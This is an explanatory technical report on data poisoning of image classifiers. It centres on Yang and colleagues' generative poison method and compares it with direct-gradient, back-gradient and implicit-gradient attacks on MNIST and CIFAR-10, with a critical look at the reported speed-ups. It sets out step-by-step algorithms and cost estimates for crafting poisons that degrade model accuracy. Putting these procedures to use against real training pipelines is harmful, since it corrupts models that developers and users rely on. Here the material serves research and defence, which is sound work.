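# Generative models for crafting poisoned training data: speed and attack strength

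## What is a poisoned training sample?

A poisoned training sample, or poison, is an example that somebody has made or altered so that a machine-learning model trained on it performs worse. Interfering with a model in this way is called data poisoning. It is possible because developers collect training data in bulk from websites, public datasets and outside vendors, and nobody can inspect all of it. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), the first known poisoning attack took place in 2006, against a system that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Two years later, researchers poisoned a spam filter by filling training spam with words that are common in legitimate email, and the filter began to flag legitimate email as spam.

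Attackers usually craft an effective poison for a neural network by adjusting it step by step while checking its effect on the model, which is slow. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, instead trained a second network to make the poisons. Such a network, called a generator, outputs either poisons or the changes that turn clean samples into poisons. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, count generative attacks as one of six families of poisoning algorithm.

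### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It uses its weights to turn the numbers that represent an image into a probability for each class. The poisoning experiments repeatedly use two image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST holds 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour images in ten classes, such as birds and ships, with 3,072 numbers per image. In Yang and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the victim model (the model that trains on the poisoned data) had about 51,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards.

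The loss is a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, which for one image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class. A model that gives the right digit a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 on that image; at a probability of 0.01 the loss is about 4.6. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient lists how fast the loss would change with each weight, and the training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it:

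w′ = w − α · ∂L/∂w

Here w stands for the weights, L for the loss on the current samples and α for the step size. The program repeats this update over the whole dataset many times.

A model updates on every training sample by the same rule, regardless of where the sample came from. Training on a picture of a 5 labeled 6 therefore makes the model more likely to read similar shapes as 6. Yang and colleagues' attacker starts with such a sample, lets the victim model take one training step on it, and then measures the model's loss on ordinary digits. The attacker alters the picture to make that loss as high as possible.

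### Poisons and adversarial examples

A poisoned training sample changes the weights a model learns, so the model later makes errors on inputs the attacker never touched. Adversarial examples, the better-known way of making a classifier fail, are test inputs with small changes that lead an already trained model to a wrong answer. They leave the weights unchanged, so the model handles the next unaltered input normally. The two techniques overlap. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) showed that adversarial examples work as strong poisons when used as training data.

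Poisoning attacks also differ in which inputs they are meant to affect. Indiscriminate attacks, the subject of this report, lower accuracy across all inputs. NIST calls them availability poisoning. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify a few chosen inputs without changing its other answers. A backdoor attack trains the model to make errors whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, so the attacker has to control some test inputs as well as some training data.

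### Measuring the damage

Clean test accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that a model classifies correctly. Attack strength, which papers call effectiveness or efficacy, is how much poisoning lowers that accuracy. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) measure it in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They train the victim model on clean data, retrain it from scratch in the same way with the poisons included, and subtract the second accuracy from the first.

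The model that Yang and colleagues attacked classified 96.82% of MNIST test digits correctly before poisoning and 16.59% after their generator's attack. Guessing among ten equally common classes gives 10%, so the attack removed most of what the model had learned. The 16.59% is the lowest accuracy the model reached while the attackers fed poisoned samples, one per attack, into a network they had already trained. This is an easier test for an attack than retraining from scratch on a large, mostly clean dataset, and Yang and colleagues expected regular retraining at larger scale to weaken the effect.

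### Injecting new samples or perturbing existing ones

In the injection setting, the attacker adds new samples to the training data without changing the existing ones. The poisoning fraction measures the size of the attack as the number of injected poisons divided by the number of clean training samples, so even a fraction of 100% leaves half of the combined dataset clean. Lu and colleagues mostly work at 3%, or 1,050 poisons for their CIFAR-10 training split of 35,000 images. They regard injection as the more realistic threat because it requires no break-in. An attacker can put poisoned images on the web and wait for someone to collect them.

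In the perturbation setting, somebody slightly changes samples that are already in the dataset, usually most or all of them. Each image x becomes x + δ, and the perturbation bound ε caps the change δ to any one pixel. A common choice is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale that runs from 0 to 255, which most papers treat as invisible to people. (Many papers also write ε for the poisoning fraction. Here it always means the perturbation bound.)

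Lu and colleagues write both settings as nearly the same optimisation. With C for the clean training data, P for the poisons and V for a set of clean validation images:

- Injection: choose P to maximise L(V, w\*), where w\* minimises L(C ∪ P, w).
- Perturbation: choose P to maximise L(V, w\*), where w\* minimises L(P, w).

Each is a bilevel problem, meaning that the quantity to maximise depends on the solution of a second optimisation, here the victim's training. The formulas differ only in that C drops out of the second line, because the perturbed images have replaced the clean ones.

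That difference has a very large effect on the accuracy figures. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) perturbed varying shares of CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on each mixture and, for comparison, on the clean remainder alone.

| Share of training images perturbed | Clean test accuracy, whole mixture | Clean test accuracy, clean remainder only |
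|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | none left |

Accuracy holds up until the last clean images are gone, then collapses. With 80% of the images perturbed, the model does slightly better than when it trains on the clean 20% alone, so the perturbed images did no harm. The model mostly learned nothing from them, and 10,000 clean images were enough for it to learn the task. An injection attack is harder because it has to undo what the model learns from clean data. When Lu and colleagues injected this same type of noise at a poisoning fraction of 3%, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.95% to 94.76%. The same method therefore lowers accuracy by 0.19 points as an injection attack and by 75.02 points in the other setting. A ranking that mixed the two kinds of figure would mostly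 sort papers by how much clean data they left in place, and an injection attack that lowers accuracy by a few points may well be the greater technical achievement.

### The same mathematics as protection

Huang and colleagues' unlearnable examples are training data with small perturbations that cause models trained on them to fail on clean data. They intended the method for owners of images, who can alter every image before releasing it, as an outside attacker rarely can. A person could perturb photographs before posting them, so that a company that scraped them would gain little from training on them.

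Some poisoning methods add noise that lowers the model's loss on the training images. They alternate between training a model for a few steps and adjusting each image for a few steps, within the perturbation bound, to push the model's loss on it towards zero. An image with almost no loss produces almost no gradient, so the model learns little from what the image shows. A variant adds one fixed pattern to every image of a class. The model then learns to recognize the pattern instead of the object, so it performs poorly on test images, which lack the pattern.

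The opposite approach is to raise the loss, as adversarial examples do. Huang and colleagues found that this did not work when they computed the noise separately for each image, but *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* reported that it did work with perturbations that push each image towards a chosen wrong class. The two methods were compared on a face-recognition task at the same bound of 8/255, where all the training photographs of the protected people were perturbed. Huang and colleagues' loss-lowering noise cut recognition of those people to 16%, and the perturbations from *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* cut it to 8%.

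The face experiment also shows that a protector can succeed without controlling the whole dataset. Huang and colleagues perturbed the photographs of only 50 people and left those of 10,525 others clean, and the model still recognised the others 86% of the time. The protection depended on leaving no clean photographs of the 50 in the dataset. It was also partial, because a system that only had to judge whether two photographs showed the same person still worked well on the protected faces, having learned general facial features from everyone else.

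In *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish work on unlearnable data from malicious poisoning by its intent, but acknowledge that the same techniques could serve anti-competitive or hostile ends. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual names, calling the person who adds the perturbation the protector and anyone who trains on the data without permission the adversary.

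The protector is at a disadvantage against the trainer. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) studied two tools for cloaking photographs, Fawkes (more than 500,000 downloads) and LowKey. A user perturbs a picture once, before posting it, and the perturbation must then defeat every model that anyone later trains on it. The trainer can keep the pictures and wait for better methods. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call the result "a false sense of security". Later evidence has not done much to answer this criticism. Zhang and colleagues find that researchers still test most protections against adversaries who adapt weakly or not at all. A low accuracy figure in a paper on unlearnable examples is therefore good evidence about the training methods in that paper but weak evidence about later ones.

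### What the attacker knows

An attack's strength also depends on what the attacker is assumed to know. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the model and its training data, from black-box attacks, which assume little or none, with a range of gray-box attacks in between. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim model's structure and exact weights. Lu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training data, the model and the training procedure, but not the test data.

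An attacker who cannot see the victim model can train a surrogate, or stand-in, and craft poisons against it in the hope that they transfer. Owners who protect their own images are nearly always in this position. In Huang and colleagues' setting, the protector holds only part of the training set, cannot influence training and cannot revise the images after release. White-box results, which assume access to the victim model, show the worst case a defender might face from an attack. Zhang and colleagues point out that black-box results are the ones that matter for protection, because the owner can rarely inspect the service that will process the images.

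Yang and colleagues' attacker can give a poison any label, so an image of a 5 can enter the data labelled as a 6. A clean-label attacker controls only the image and has to accept the label that someone else gives it. This constraint makes the attack harder, and it is common in practice. Antivirus companies, for example, accept files from anyone and assign the labels themselves.

### Autoencoders and adversarial networks

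Most generators that matter for poisoning build on one of two older designs. One is the autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrower layer. Yang and colleagues' generator for MNIST takes in 784 pixels, passes them through two layers of 200 units and outputs 784 pixels. The narrower layers force it to keep the main features of a digit and drop the rest. A network that can already redraw a clean image is a convenient starting point for an attacker, who can train it further so that the redrawn image does damage while still resembling the original.

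A generative adversarial network, a design from 2014, consists of two networks that improve by training against each other. A generator makes synthetic samples, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The generator is updated using the discriminator's gradients. Yang and colleagues adapted this design by replacing the discriminator with the victim model. The victim trains on the poison rather than judging whether images are real, and its loss on normal data, together with the gradients of that loss, is used to update the generator.

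## Why is it slow to compute poisons one at a time?

An attacker can find out how much harm a poison does only by training a model on it. For a single poison with pixel values x and a fixed label t, the injection problem from the previous section becomes:

choose x to maximise L(V, w\*(x)), where w\*(x) minimises L(C ∪ {(x, t)}, w).

The clean loss L(V, w\*) depends only on the validation images and the weights, so changing a pixel of the poison x affects it only by changing the weights at which training ends. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) points out that the attacker therefore has to retrain the model for every candidate x. Holding the weights fixed does not work, because the gradient of the clean loss with respect to x is then zero. Adversarial examples take much less computation because their pixels feed directly into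 the loss, so one backward pass through the trained network gives the gradient with respect to every pixel.

The chain rule splits the gradient that the attacker wants into two parts:

∂L(V, w\*)/∂x = (∂w\*/∂x)ᵀ · ∇L(V, w\*)

Here ∇L(V, w\*) is the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the weights, which any training program can compute. ∂w\*/∂x is harder to compute. It lists how far each trained weight would move if a given pixel changed. The MNIST network that Yang and colleagues attacked has about 51,000 weights and 784 input pixels, so ∂w\*/∂x has about 40 million entries, and every entry depends on the whole training run.

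### The gradient through one training step

The problem becomes manageable if training consists of a single step. The update rule from the previous section, applied once to the poison, gives

w′ = w − α · ∂L(x, w)/∂w

where L(x, w) is the loss on the poison. The starting weights do not depend on x, so differentiating with respect to x leaves only the last term:

∂w′/∂x = −α · ∂²L(x, w)/∂w∂x

Putting this into the chain rule gives

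∂L(V, w′)/∂x = −α · [∂²L(x, w)/∂x∂w] · ∇L(V, w′)

The term in brackets is a mixed second derivative. The training step already uses the derivative of the poison's loss with respect to the weights, and the attacker has to know how that derivative changes when a pixel changes.

The full calculation can be written out for a model with one weight, w. The model predicts wx, and its loss is ½(wx − t)², where t is the label. The only clean point is x = 1 with label 1, the poison is x = 2 with label 0, and α = 0.1. Before the attack, w = 1, so the model fits the clean point perfectly.

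The derivative of the poison's loss with respect to w is (wx − t)x = 4, so the training step moves the weight from 1 to 0.6. The clean loss rises from 0 to ½(0.6 − 1)² = 0.08, and its derivative with respect to the new weight is −0.4. The mixed second derivative of the poison's loss is 2wx − t = 4. The gradient of the clean loss with respect to x is therefore −0.1 × 4 × (−0.4) = 0.16, so the attacker should make x larger.

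A reader can check the algebra by finite differences, which means changing x slightly, repeating the training step and measuring the change in the clean loss.

| Poison x | Weight after the step | Clean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.99 | 0.60399 | 0.078412 |
| 2.00 | 0.60000 | 0.080000 |
| 2.01 | 0.59599 | 0.081612 |

Going from 2.00 to 2.01 raises the loss by 0.001612, and dividing by 0.01 gives 0.1612. Comparing 1.99 with 2.01 instead gives 0.1600. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) explain in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that a one-sided comparison has an error proportional to the size of the nudge, and that this error cancels when the nudges go both ways. Making the nudge very small does not solve the problem, because the two losses are then the same in almost every digit and subtracting them leaves mostly rounding error. They expect neural networks to tolerate such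 inaccuracies, and consider the main obstacle to be that every input needs its own nudge.

### The direct gradient method

Yang and colleagues derived the one-step formula but judged the mixed second derivative too difficult to compute, whether by an explicit formula or by a procedure like backpropagation. They used finite differences on the real network instead. Their direct gradient method works as follows:

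1. Train the network on clean data to obtain the weights w. Take a mislabelled training image, such as the 5 labelled 6, as the first version of the poison.
2. Let the network take one training step on the poison, and add up its losses on a group of clean images.
3. Add a small amount to the first pixel of the poison, update the network on the altered poison and measure the loss on the clean group again. Divide the change in loss by the size of the nudge. Do the same for every other pixel.
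4. Move each pixel by a fixed amount, for example 0.1, in whichever direction raised the clean loss.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the clean loss changes by less than a set threshold.

Step 4 uses only the sign of each estimate, so a small error in its size doesn't change the attacker's move. In the one-weight example, the attacker would move x from 2 to 2.1 whether the estimate was 0.1600 or 0.1612, and the clean loss would rise from 0.08 to about 0.097.

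The published pseudocode applies each trial update to w′, the weights after a step on the poison, although the derivation starts from w. If the attacker then subtracts the loss found in step 2, the result mostly reflects the effect of a second step on the poison. In the one-weight example, the result is about 12.6 instead of 0.16.

Optimising the poison makes the attack stronger. With a clean group of 100 images, the mislabelled digit alone lowered the MNIST model's accuracy to about 70%, and repeated adjustment lowered it to about 10%. Starting from a real image worked faster than starting from random noise. When Yang and colleagues started from noise with the label 6, the poison turned into a blurry shape close to a 6. They had expected something very unlike a 6, and suggested that an image with a similar structure but different features may disrupt learning the most.

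The price follows directly from steps 2 and 3. Let d be the number of pixel values, n the number of clean images in the group, U the cost of one training update on the poison, F the cost of running one image through the network, and R the number of rounds. Then

cost of one poison = R × (d + 1) × (U + n × F)

| Work per round | MNIST (d = 784) | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) |
|---|---|---|
| Training updates | 785 | 3,073 |
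| Clean images evaluated, group of 100 | 78,500 | 307,300 |
| Clean images evaluated, group of 1,000 | 785,000 | 3,073,000 |

A larger network also raises U and F, so moving to both bigger images and bigger models multiplies the computing time twice. The attacker can save time with a smaller clean group, but Yang and colleagues found that the attack then progressed less steadily, because a few unusual images had more influence on the estimates. They measured just under an hour to compute one CIFAR-10 poison with a clean group of 1,000. At that rate, the 1,050 poisons in a 3% attack on 35,000 images would take about six weeks.

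### Automatic differentiation

Automatic differentiation avoids most of that work. It treats a program as a chain of elementary operations with known derivatives and combines those derivatives using the chain rule. Its reverse mode, of which backpropagation is a special case, runs the program forwards once, stores the intermediate results, and then works backwards from the output to every input. For a function of n inputs, finite differences take n + 1 evaluations and give an inexact gradient, while reverse mode computes the exact gradient with a constant multiple of the work of one evaluation, however large n is (*How to Look Inside the Black Box*, 2026). According to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), people now use finite differences mainly for functions with few inputs whose code they cannot see, and for checking that gradient code is correct.

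The same technique handles second derivatives. The matrix of all second derivatives of a loss with respect to the weights, called the Hessian, would have about 2.6 billion entries for the small MNIST network, but an attacker needs only its product with one vector. *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (Pearlmutter, 1993) showed how to compute this product exactly, without forming the matrix, with about as much computation as one gradient. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, so one can approximate the product by moving the weights slightly along the vector and comparing the gradients before and after. Pearlmutter's method gets the exact product by differentiating the gradient program along that direction.

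The same approach works for mixed second derivatives. In the one-weight example, the derivative of the poison's loss with respect to the poison is (wx − t)w, which equals 2 at w = 1. The mixed second derivative has to be multiplied by the clean-loss gradient, −0.4. Moving the weight by a hundredth of that gradient, to 0.996, changes the derivative to 1.984032. The difference divided by 0.01 is −1.5968, and multiplying by −α gives 0.1597, close to the exact 0.16. For an image, this takes two gradients of the poison's loss whether it has 784 pixels or 3,072, because the weights move along a single direction and each gradient covers all the pixels at once.

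In practice, a Hessian-vector product takes longer to compute than a gradient. A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, a site linked to the machine-learning conference ICLR, timed these products on three standard networks. They took two to three times as long as a gradient in the software library JAX. In PyTorch, whose tools for this were at an early stage, they took four to five times as long on two of the networks.

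By the benchmark's rule of thumb, a gradient takes about as much computation as two forward passes, and a Hessian-vector product about as much as four. One round of the attack with 100 clean images therefore needs the equivalent of roughly 200 forward passes, nearly all of them for the clean-loss gradient. The direct gradient method needs about 80,000 on MNIST and 310,000 on CIFAR-10. These are operation counts, not measured times, but the gap is so wide that a speed-up over the direct gradient method is weak evidence for the value of a generator, because automatic differentiation would have saved much of the same time without one. Its absence in 2017 is easier to understand given that Baydin and colleagues described general-purpose automatic differentiation tools as long missing from machine learning and only slowly coming into use.

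### Unrolling the training run

A one-step gradient, even when it is fast to compute, covers only one training step, and a real victim model takes thousands, mostly on clean data. Unrolling extends the calculation by differentiating through T training steps as one long program. *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways of doing this. Forward mode updates the derivatives as training proceeds, so it does not store the training history, but its computation grows with the number of quantities being optimised, which for a poison is the number of pixels. Reverse mode avoids that growth but needs the weights from every step, in reverse order.

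Storing every intermediate state of training is impractical at scale. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that applying automatic differentiation naively to a whole MNIST training run would take terabytes of memory. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) showed that training by gradient descent with momentum is reversible in exact arithmetic, so a program can recompute the earlier weights from the final ones instead of storing them.

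Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, turned this idea into a poisoning attack. They train the model for T steps, compute the clean-loss gradient at the end, and walk back through the steps. At each one they do three things:

- add that step's contribution to the poison's gradient, using the mixed second derivative as in the one-step formula;
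- use a Hessian-vector product to convert the clean-loss gradient into its value one step earlier;
- undo the weight update by adding back the gradient that training subtracted.

The time grows in proportion to T, but the memory does not grow with T. The attack approximates full training by a shortened run, with T between 60 and 200 in the experiments. It also recovers the earlier weights only approximately, because it no longer has them and must undo each update using the gradient at the later weights. In the one-weight example, undoing the update from 0.6 gives 0.84 instead of 1. The example uses a large step, and smaller steps reduce the error, but Engstrom and colleagues are right to class plain gradient descent as non-reversible, whereas Muñoz-González and colleagues treat it as reversible.

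With back-gradient optimisation, computing time no longer grows with the number of pixels, but the other factors still multiply it. Muñoz-González and colleagues cycle through the poisons, optimising one at a time while holding the others fixed, and every update requires a new training run. They used correspondingly small training sets. With 1,000 MNIST training images, a poisoning fraction below 6% nearly doubled the error of a simple linear classifier. When Lu and colleagues ran the attack on the full dataset against a small convolutional network, it took 2,153 hours.

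Engstrom and colleagues have since made the exact calculation practical for long training runs. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves the weights at a few points and re-runs short stretches of training to recover the rest. It stores on the order of k·logₖ(T) sets of weights and runs the training 1 + logₖ(T) times, where the user chooses k. With T = 1,000 and k = 10, it stores roughly 30 sets instead of 1,000 but runs the training four times. Differentiating backwards through steps that themselves contain a backward pass multiplies the computation by a further two to three.

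They found that exact gradients were often infinite or useless for ordinary training procedures, because a tiny change to the data could alter the result of training erratically. They therefore changed the network so that its trained weights responded more smoothly to changes in the data, for instance by replacing one type of pooling layer and scaling down the final outputs. They then replaced 1,000 of the 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images with poisons optimised together, and test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The same poisons lowered the accuracy of a model trained without these changes from 92.8% to 82.6%, so the attack does not depend on the victim adopting them.

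### The implicit formula

An attacker can also skip the training history altogether. If training has reached a minimum, the gradient of the training loss is zero there, and it must remain zero when the poison changes slightly and the weights adjust. Differentiating that condition gives

∂L(V, w\*)/∂x = −[∂²L/∂x∂w] · H⁻¹ · ∇L(V, w\*)

where L inside the brackets is the training loss, including the poison, and H is its Hessian with respect to the weights. The formula is the one-step gradient with the step size α replaced by the inverse of H, which accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data resists a change in each direction.

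In the one-weight example, suppose the model now trains to convergence on both the clean point and the poison. The weight settles at 0.2 and the clean loss at 0.32. The Hessian is 5, the mixed derivative is 0.8, and the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the weight is −0.8. The gradient of the clean loss with respect to the poison is therefore −0.8 × (1/5) × (−0.8) = 0.128.

Inverting H directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights and memory proportional to its square, so it is practical only for very small models. The usual alternative is to solve Hv = ∇L(V, w\*) for the vector v. The conjugate gradient method does this iteratively, computing one Hessian-vector product per iteration. In exact arithmetic it needs at most as many iterations as there are weights, but in practice people stop far earlier and accept an approximate solution.

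The inverse can be approximated with less computation. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) describes replacing it with the first few terms of an infinite series, which becomes inaccurate when the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. Some methods use a cruder approximation and treat H as the identity matrix, which amounts to unrolling a single step. In the one-weight example, this would give 0.64 instead of 0.128, which is five times too large but has the right sign. With many weights, the direction can be wrong as well. Liao and colleagues propose approximating the curvature layer by layer as a compromise.

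The implicit formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that H is invertible there. Neural networks are seldom trained to a minimum because doing so takes too much computation, and conjugate gradients may fail to converge if H has directions of negative curvature. The approach can still be used against neural networks, although Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded in 2017 that this was impractical. Lu and colleagues later did it by alternating updates of the poisons and the model, computing the formula at the model's current weights.

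Unrolling and the implicit formula both give gradients for many poisons at once, so an attacker doesn't have to optimise them one at a time. But each run produces a fixed set of images, and an attacker who wants another thousand has to run the optimisation again.

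## How did the first poison generator work, and what did its speed cost?

The direct gradient method tests every pixel separately, so on CIFAR-10 it needs 3,073 training updates of the victim model to adjust one poison once. Yang and colleagues' second method needs only one update because an autoencoder generates the whole image in each round. They use the resulting change in the victim's clean loss to improve the autoencoder. In their most favourable test, the time for one poison fell from 57 minutes to 14 seconds, a factor of 239, though most of that speedup came from how they ran the slower method.

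### The generator's training loop

Before the attack, the attacker needs a trained victim model with known weights w, a set of clean images, and an autoencoder already trained to reproduce clean images. The MNIST autoencoder described earlier (784-200-200-784) has about 354,000 weights, seven times as many as the victim. For CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues used a deeper, fully connected six-layer autoencoder.

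The attack then runs as follows:

1. Take a training image and give it a wrong label, such as a 5 labelled 6. This is the first version of the poison.
2. Let the victim take one training step on the poison, starting from w.
3. Run the clean group through the updated victim. Add up the losses, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the clean images.
4. Subtract the previous round's clean loss from the new one. Combine this difference with the gradients from step 3 and use the result to update the generator.
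5. Pass the current poison through the updated generator. The output, with the same wrong label, is the next version of the poison.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the clean loss stops rising by more than a set threshold.

The attacker uses the difference in step 4 as a reward. It is positive if the latest poison did more damage than the previous one, and negative if it did less. The gradients give the direction of the update.

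The method saves computation because steps 2 and 3 run only once per round, regardless of how many pixels the image has. With a clean group of 1,000 images, a round on CIFAR-10 requires 1,000 clean-image evaluations instead of about 3 million.

On MNIST, the 5 labelled as a 6 looked much as it did under the direct gradient method. On CIFAR-10, a bird labelled as a cat turned into a pattern that Yang and colleagues found hard to identify. The loop doesn't limit how much the image can change. In *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019) write that the method scales better than attacks that solve the bilevel problem, but doesn't let the attacker control how detectable the poisons are. Yang's team proposed a detector that looks for the unusually high loss these samples produce.

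In the published pseudocode, the whole loop runs again for every poison, and the generator's weights change in every round. The attacker is still searching for one image at a time, and for MNIST adjusts 354,000 weights to set 784 pixels. Later descriptions often make the process sound faster than this. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, says the attacker trains the generator first and then produces each poison with a single forward pass. The measured times fit the pseudocode. A forward pass through the MNIST autoencoder takes about 350,000 multiplications, which a graphics card finishes in well under a millisecond, yet one MNIST poison took between 3.4 and 3.9 seconds.

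### What steers the generator

The pseudocode does not support Yang and colleagues' claim that their loop implicitly computes the mixed second derivative, which they had found too difficult to calculate directly. They argue that the victim supplies one first derivative and the generator's update takes another. But step 3 computes how the clean loss would change if the pixels of the clean images changed, which is the gradient an attacker would use to turn those images into adversarial examples. This gradient has as many entries as the generator has outputs, which is presumably why it can be used in place of the gradient at the poison.

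In the one-weight example from the previous section, the two gradients have opposite signs. The gradient with respect to the poison was 0.16, so the attacker should have raised x above 2. After the training step, the weight is 0.6, so the gradient with respect to the clean input is (0.6 × 1 − 1) × 0.6 = −0.24. An attacker who followed this second gradient and lowered the poison to 1.9 would reduce the clean loss from 0.080 to 0.065.

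The attacker could see the mistake from the reward, since the loss difference is now −0.015. Whether the reward would also correct the mistake depends on how the attacker combines the two quantities. If the attacker multiplies them, both are negative after the bad move, so their product is positive and x goes up. The clean loss then rises, the reward turns positive, the product turns negative, and x goes down again. The poison would swing back and forth without getting much stronger.

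Yang and colleagues must have used something that works better, because their attack succeeded, but they give no formula for the weighting, so anyone who tries to reproduce the method has to invent one. They also report no runs that leave out either the reward or the gradients. The gradients may well help on real images, where they could add features to the poison that push the victim towards errors. It is equally possible that the reward accounted for most of the improvement and the generator learned largely by trial and error.

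The stopping rule is also unclear. The direct gradient method stops when the clean loss changes by less than the threshold in either direction. The generator's loop, as printed, stops when the loss rises by less than the threshold, which includes any fall. The first bad proposal would then end the run before the penalty could take effect. This may be a misprint. If not, it would help explain both the short running times and the weaker results on MNIST, where the authors thought the generator converged too fast.

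The authors report the average time to generate one poison and list the pre-trained autoencoder among the things the attacker starts with. This suggests that the timings exclude the autoencoder's training, but the authors don't say so. They also don't say whether the generator keeps what it has learned from one poison when it starts on the next. If it does, later poisons should take fewer rounds than earlier ones, and an average would hide the improvement.

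### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues ran both methods on the same model of graphics card, a GeForce GTX 1080, and started each poison from a mislabelled training image. The MNIST victim was the small network described earlier, with a clean test accuracy of 96.82%, and the CIFAR-10 victim was LeNet, a small convolutional network, with 71.20%. They had not tuned either network carefully. The accuracies below are the lowest the victim reached, and the losses are the highest averages on the clean group.

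| Dataset, size of clean group | Seconds per poison: generator | Seconds per poison: direct | Speed-up | Accuracy: generator | Accuracy: direct | Clean loss: generator | Clean loss: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 | 3.88 ± 0.68 | 345.85 ± 10.50 | 89.14× | 16.59% | 8.84% | 13.67 | 13.32 |
| MNIST, 100 | 3.41 ± 0.98 | 36.18 ± 3.13 | 10.61× | 17.03% | 9.64% | 12.37 | 12.97 |
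| MNIST, 10 | 3.84 ± 0.60 | 4.18 ± 0.91 | 1.09× | 16.41% | 9.67% | 14.75 | 15.39 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 14.40 ± 1.14 | 3,447.8 ± 83.55 | 239.38× | 20.74% | 20.51% | 7.34 | 4.37 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 11.69 ± 1.46 | 580.70 ± 17.44 | 49.67× | 20.88% | 20.91% | 5.73 | 4.45 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 12.56 ± 0.77 | 259.60 ± 6.56 | 20.67× | 23.40% | 20.81% | 5.54 | 5.48 |

The generator was faster than the direct gradient method in all six comparisons, ranging from 9% faster to 239 times as fast. The generator's time hardly depends on the clean group, so this range comes almost entirely from variation in the direct gradient method's time.

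On MNIST, the generator was faster but did less damage than the direct gradient method, lowering accuracy by about 80 points compared with 87 to 88. On CIFAR-10, the two methods did almost the same damage with the larger clean groups, but with the smallest group the generator lowered accuracy by 2.6 points less. The 0.23-point gap in the headline comparison means little. If accuracy was measured on the standard 10,000 test images, its standard error is about 0.4 points at this level, and the authors report no spread across repeated attacks.

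They concluded that the generator scales better and suits larger networks. Two datasets are weak evidence for this, because the images, the victim network and the generator all changed between them. LeNet is also a small network.

The accuracies may also reflect the design of the test more than the strength of the poisons. The direct gradient method's results on MNIST are all just under 10%, close to the score of a model that gives the same answer for every digit. A large training step on one image labelled 6 could produce such a model, but the paper gives no breakdown of the model's answers. On CIFAR-10, five of the six accuracies are within half a point of each other, even though they come from two very different procedures. Something other than the quality of the poison, such as the size of the victim's training step, may have set that limit. If so, the test could not have shown which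 method makes the stronger poison.

On CIFAR-10 with a clean group of 1,000, the generator raised the average clean loss to 7.34, compared with 4.37 for the direct gradient method. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 0.06% and 1.3% for the correct class. The generator made the victim model more confident in its wrong answers, but the number of wrong answers was nearly the same with both methods, so the higher loss does not help an attacker who wants to lower accuracy.

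### Where the factor of 239 comes from

The speed-up is largest with the largest clean group, but an attacker using the direct gradient method has little reason to choose a group that large. Going from 10 clean images to 1,000 made that method take 83 times as long on MNIST and 13 times as long on CIFAR-10, while lowering the victim's accuracy by only a further 0.83 points on MNIST and 0.30 points on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues found that larger groups made the attack steadier, and also stronger when the poison started from random noise. But both methods in this comparison started from real images, where the smallest group did nearly as well.

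It is fairer to compare how long each method takes to do the same damage. On CIFAR-10, the direct gradient method with 10 clean images lowered the victim model's accuracy to 20.81% in 259.6 seconds. The generator lowered it to 20.74% in 14.40 seconds, about 18 times as fast. With 100 clean images, the generator reached 20.88% in 11.69 seconds, about 22 times as fast as that direct gradient run.

The generator still saves a lot of time. With the small clean group, it would need about four hours to make 1,050 CIFAR-10 poisons, not counting pre-training, while the direct gradient method would need about three days. The previous section's estimate of about six weeks was for the slowest setting.

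The generator's advantage disappears on MNIST. The direct gradient method with 10 clean images took 4.18 seconds and reduced accuracy to 9.67%, lower than the generator did in any setting. The generator's fastest setting took 0.77 seconds less but reduced the victim's accuracy only to 17.03%. The direct gradient method may have reached 17% some rounds before its 4.18-second run ended, so it could even have been faster at doing equal damage.

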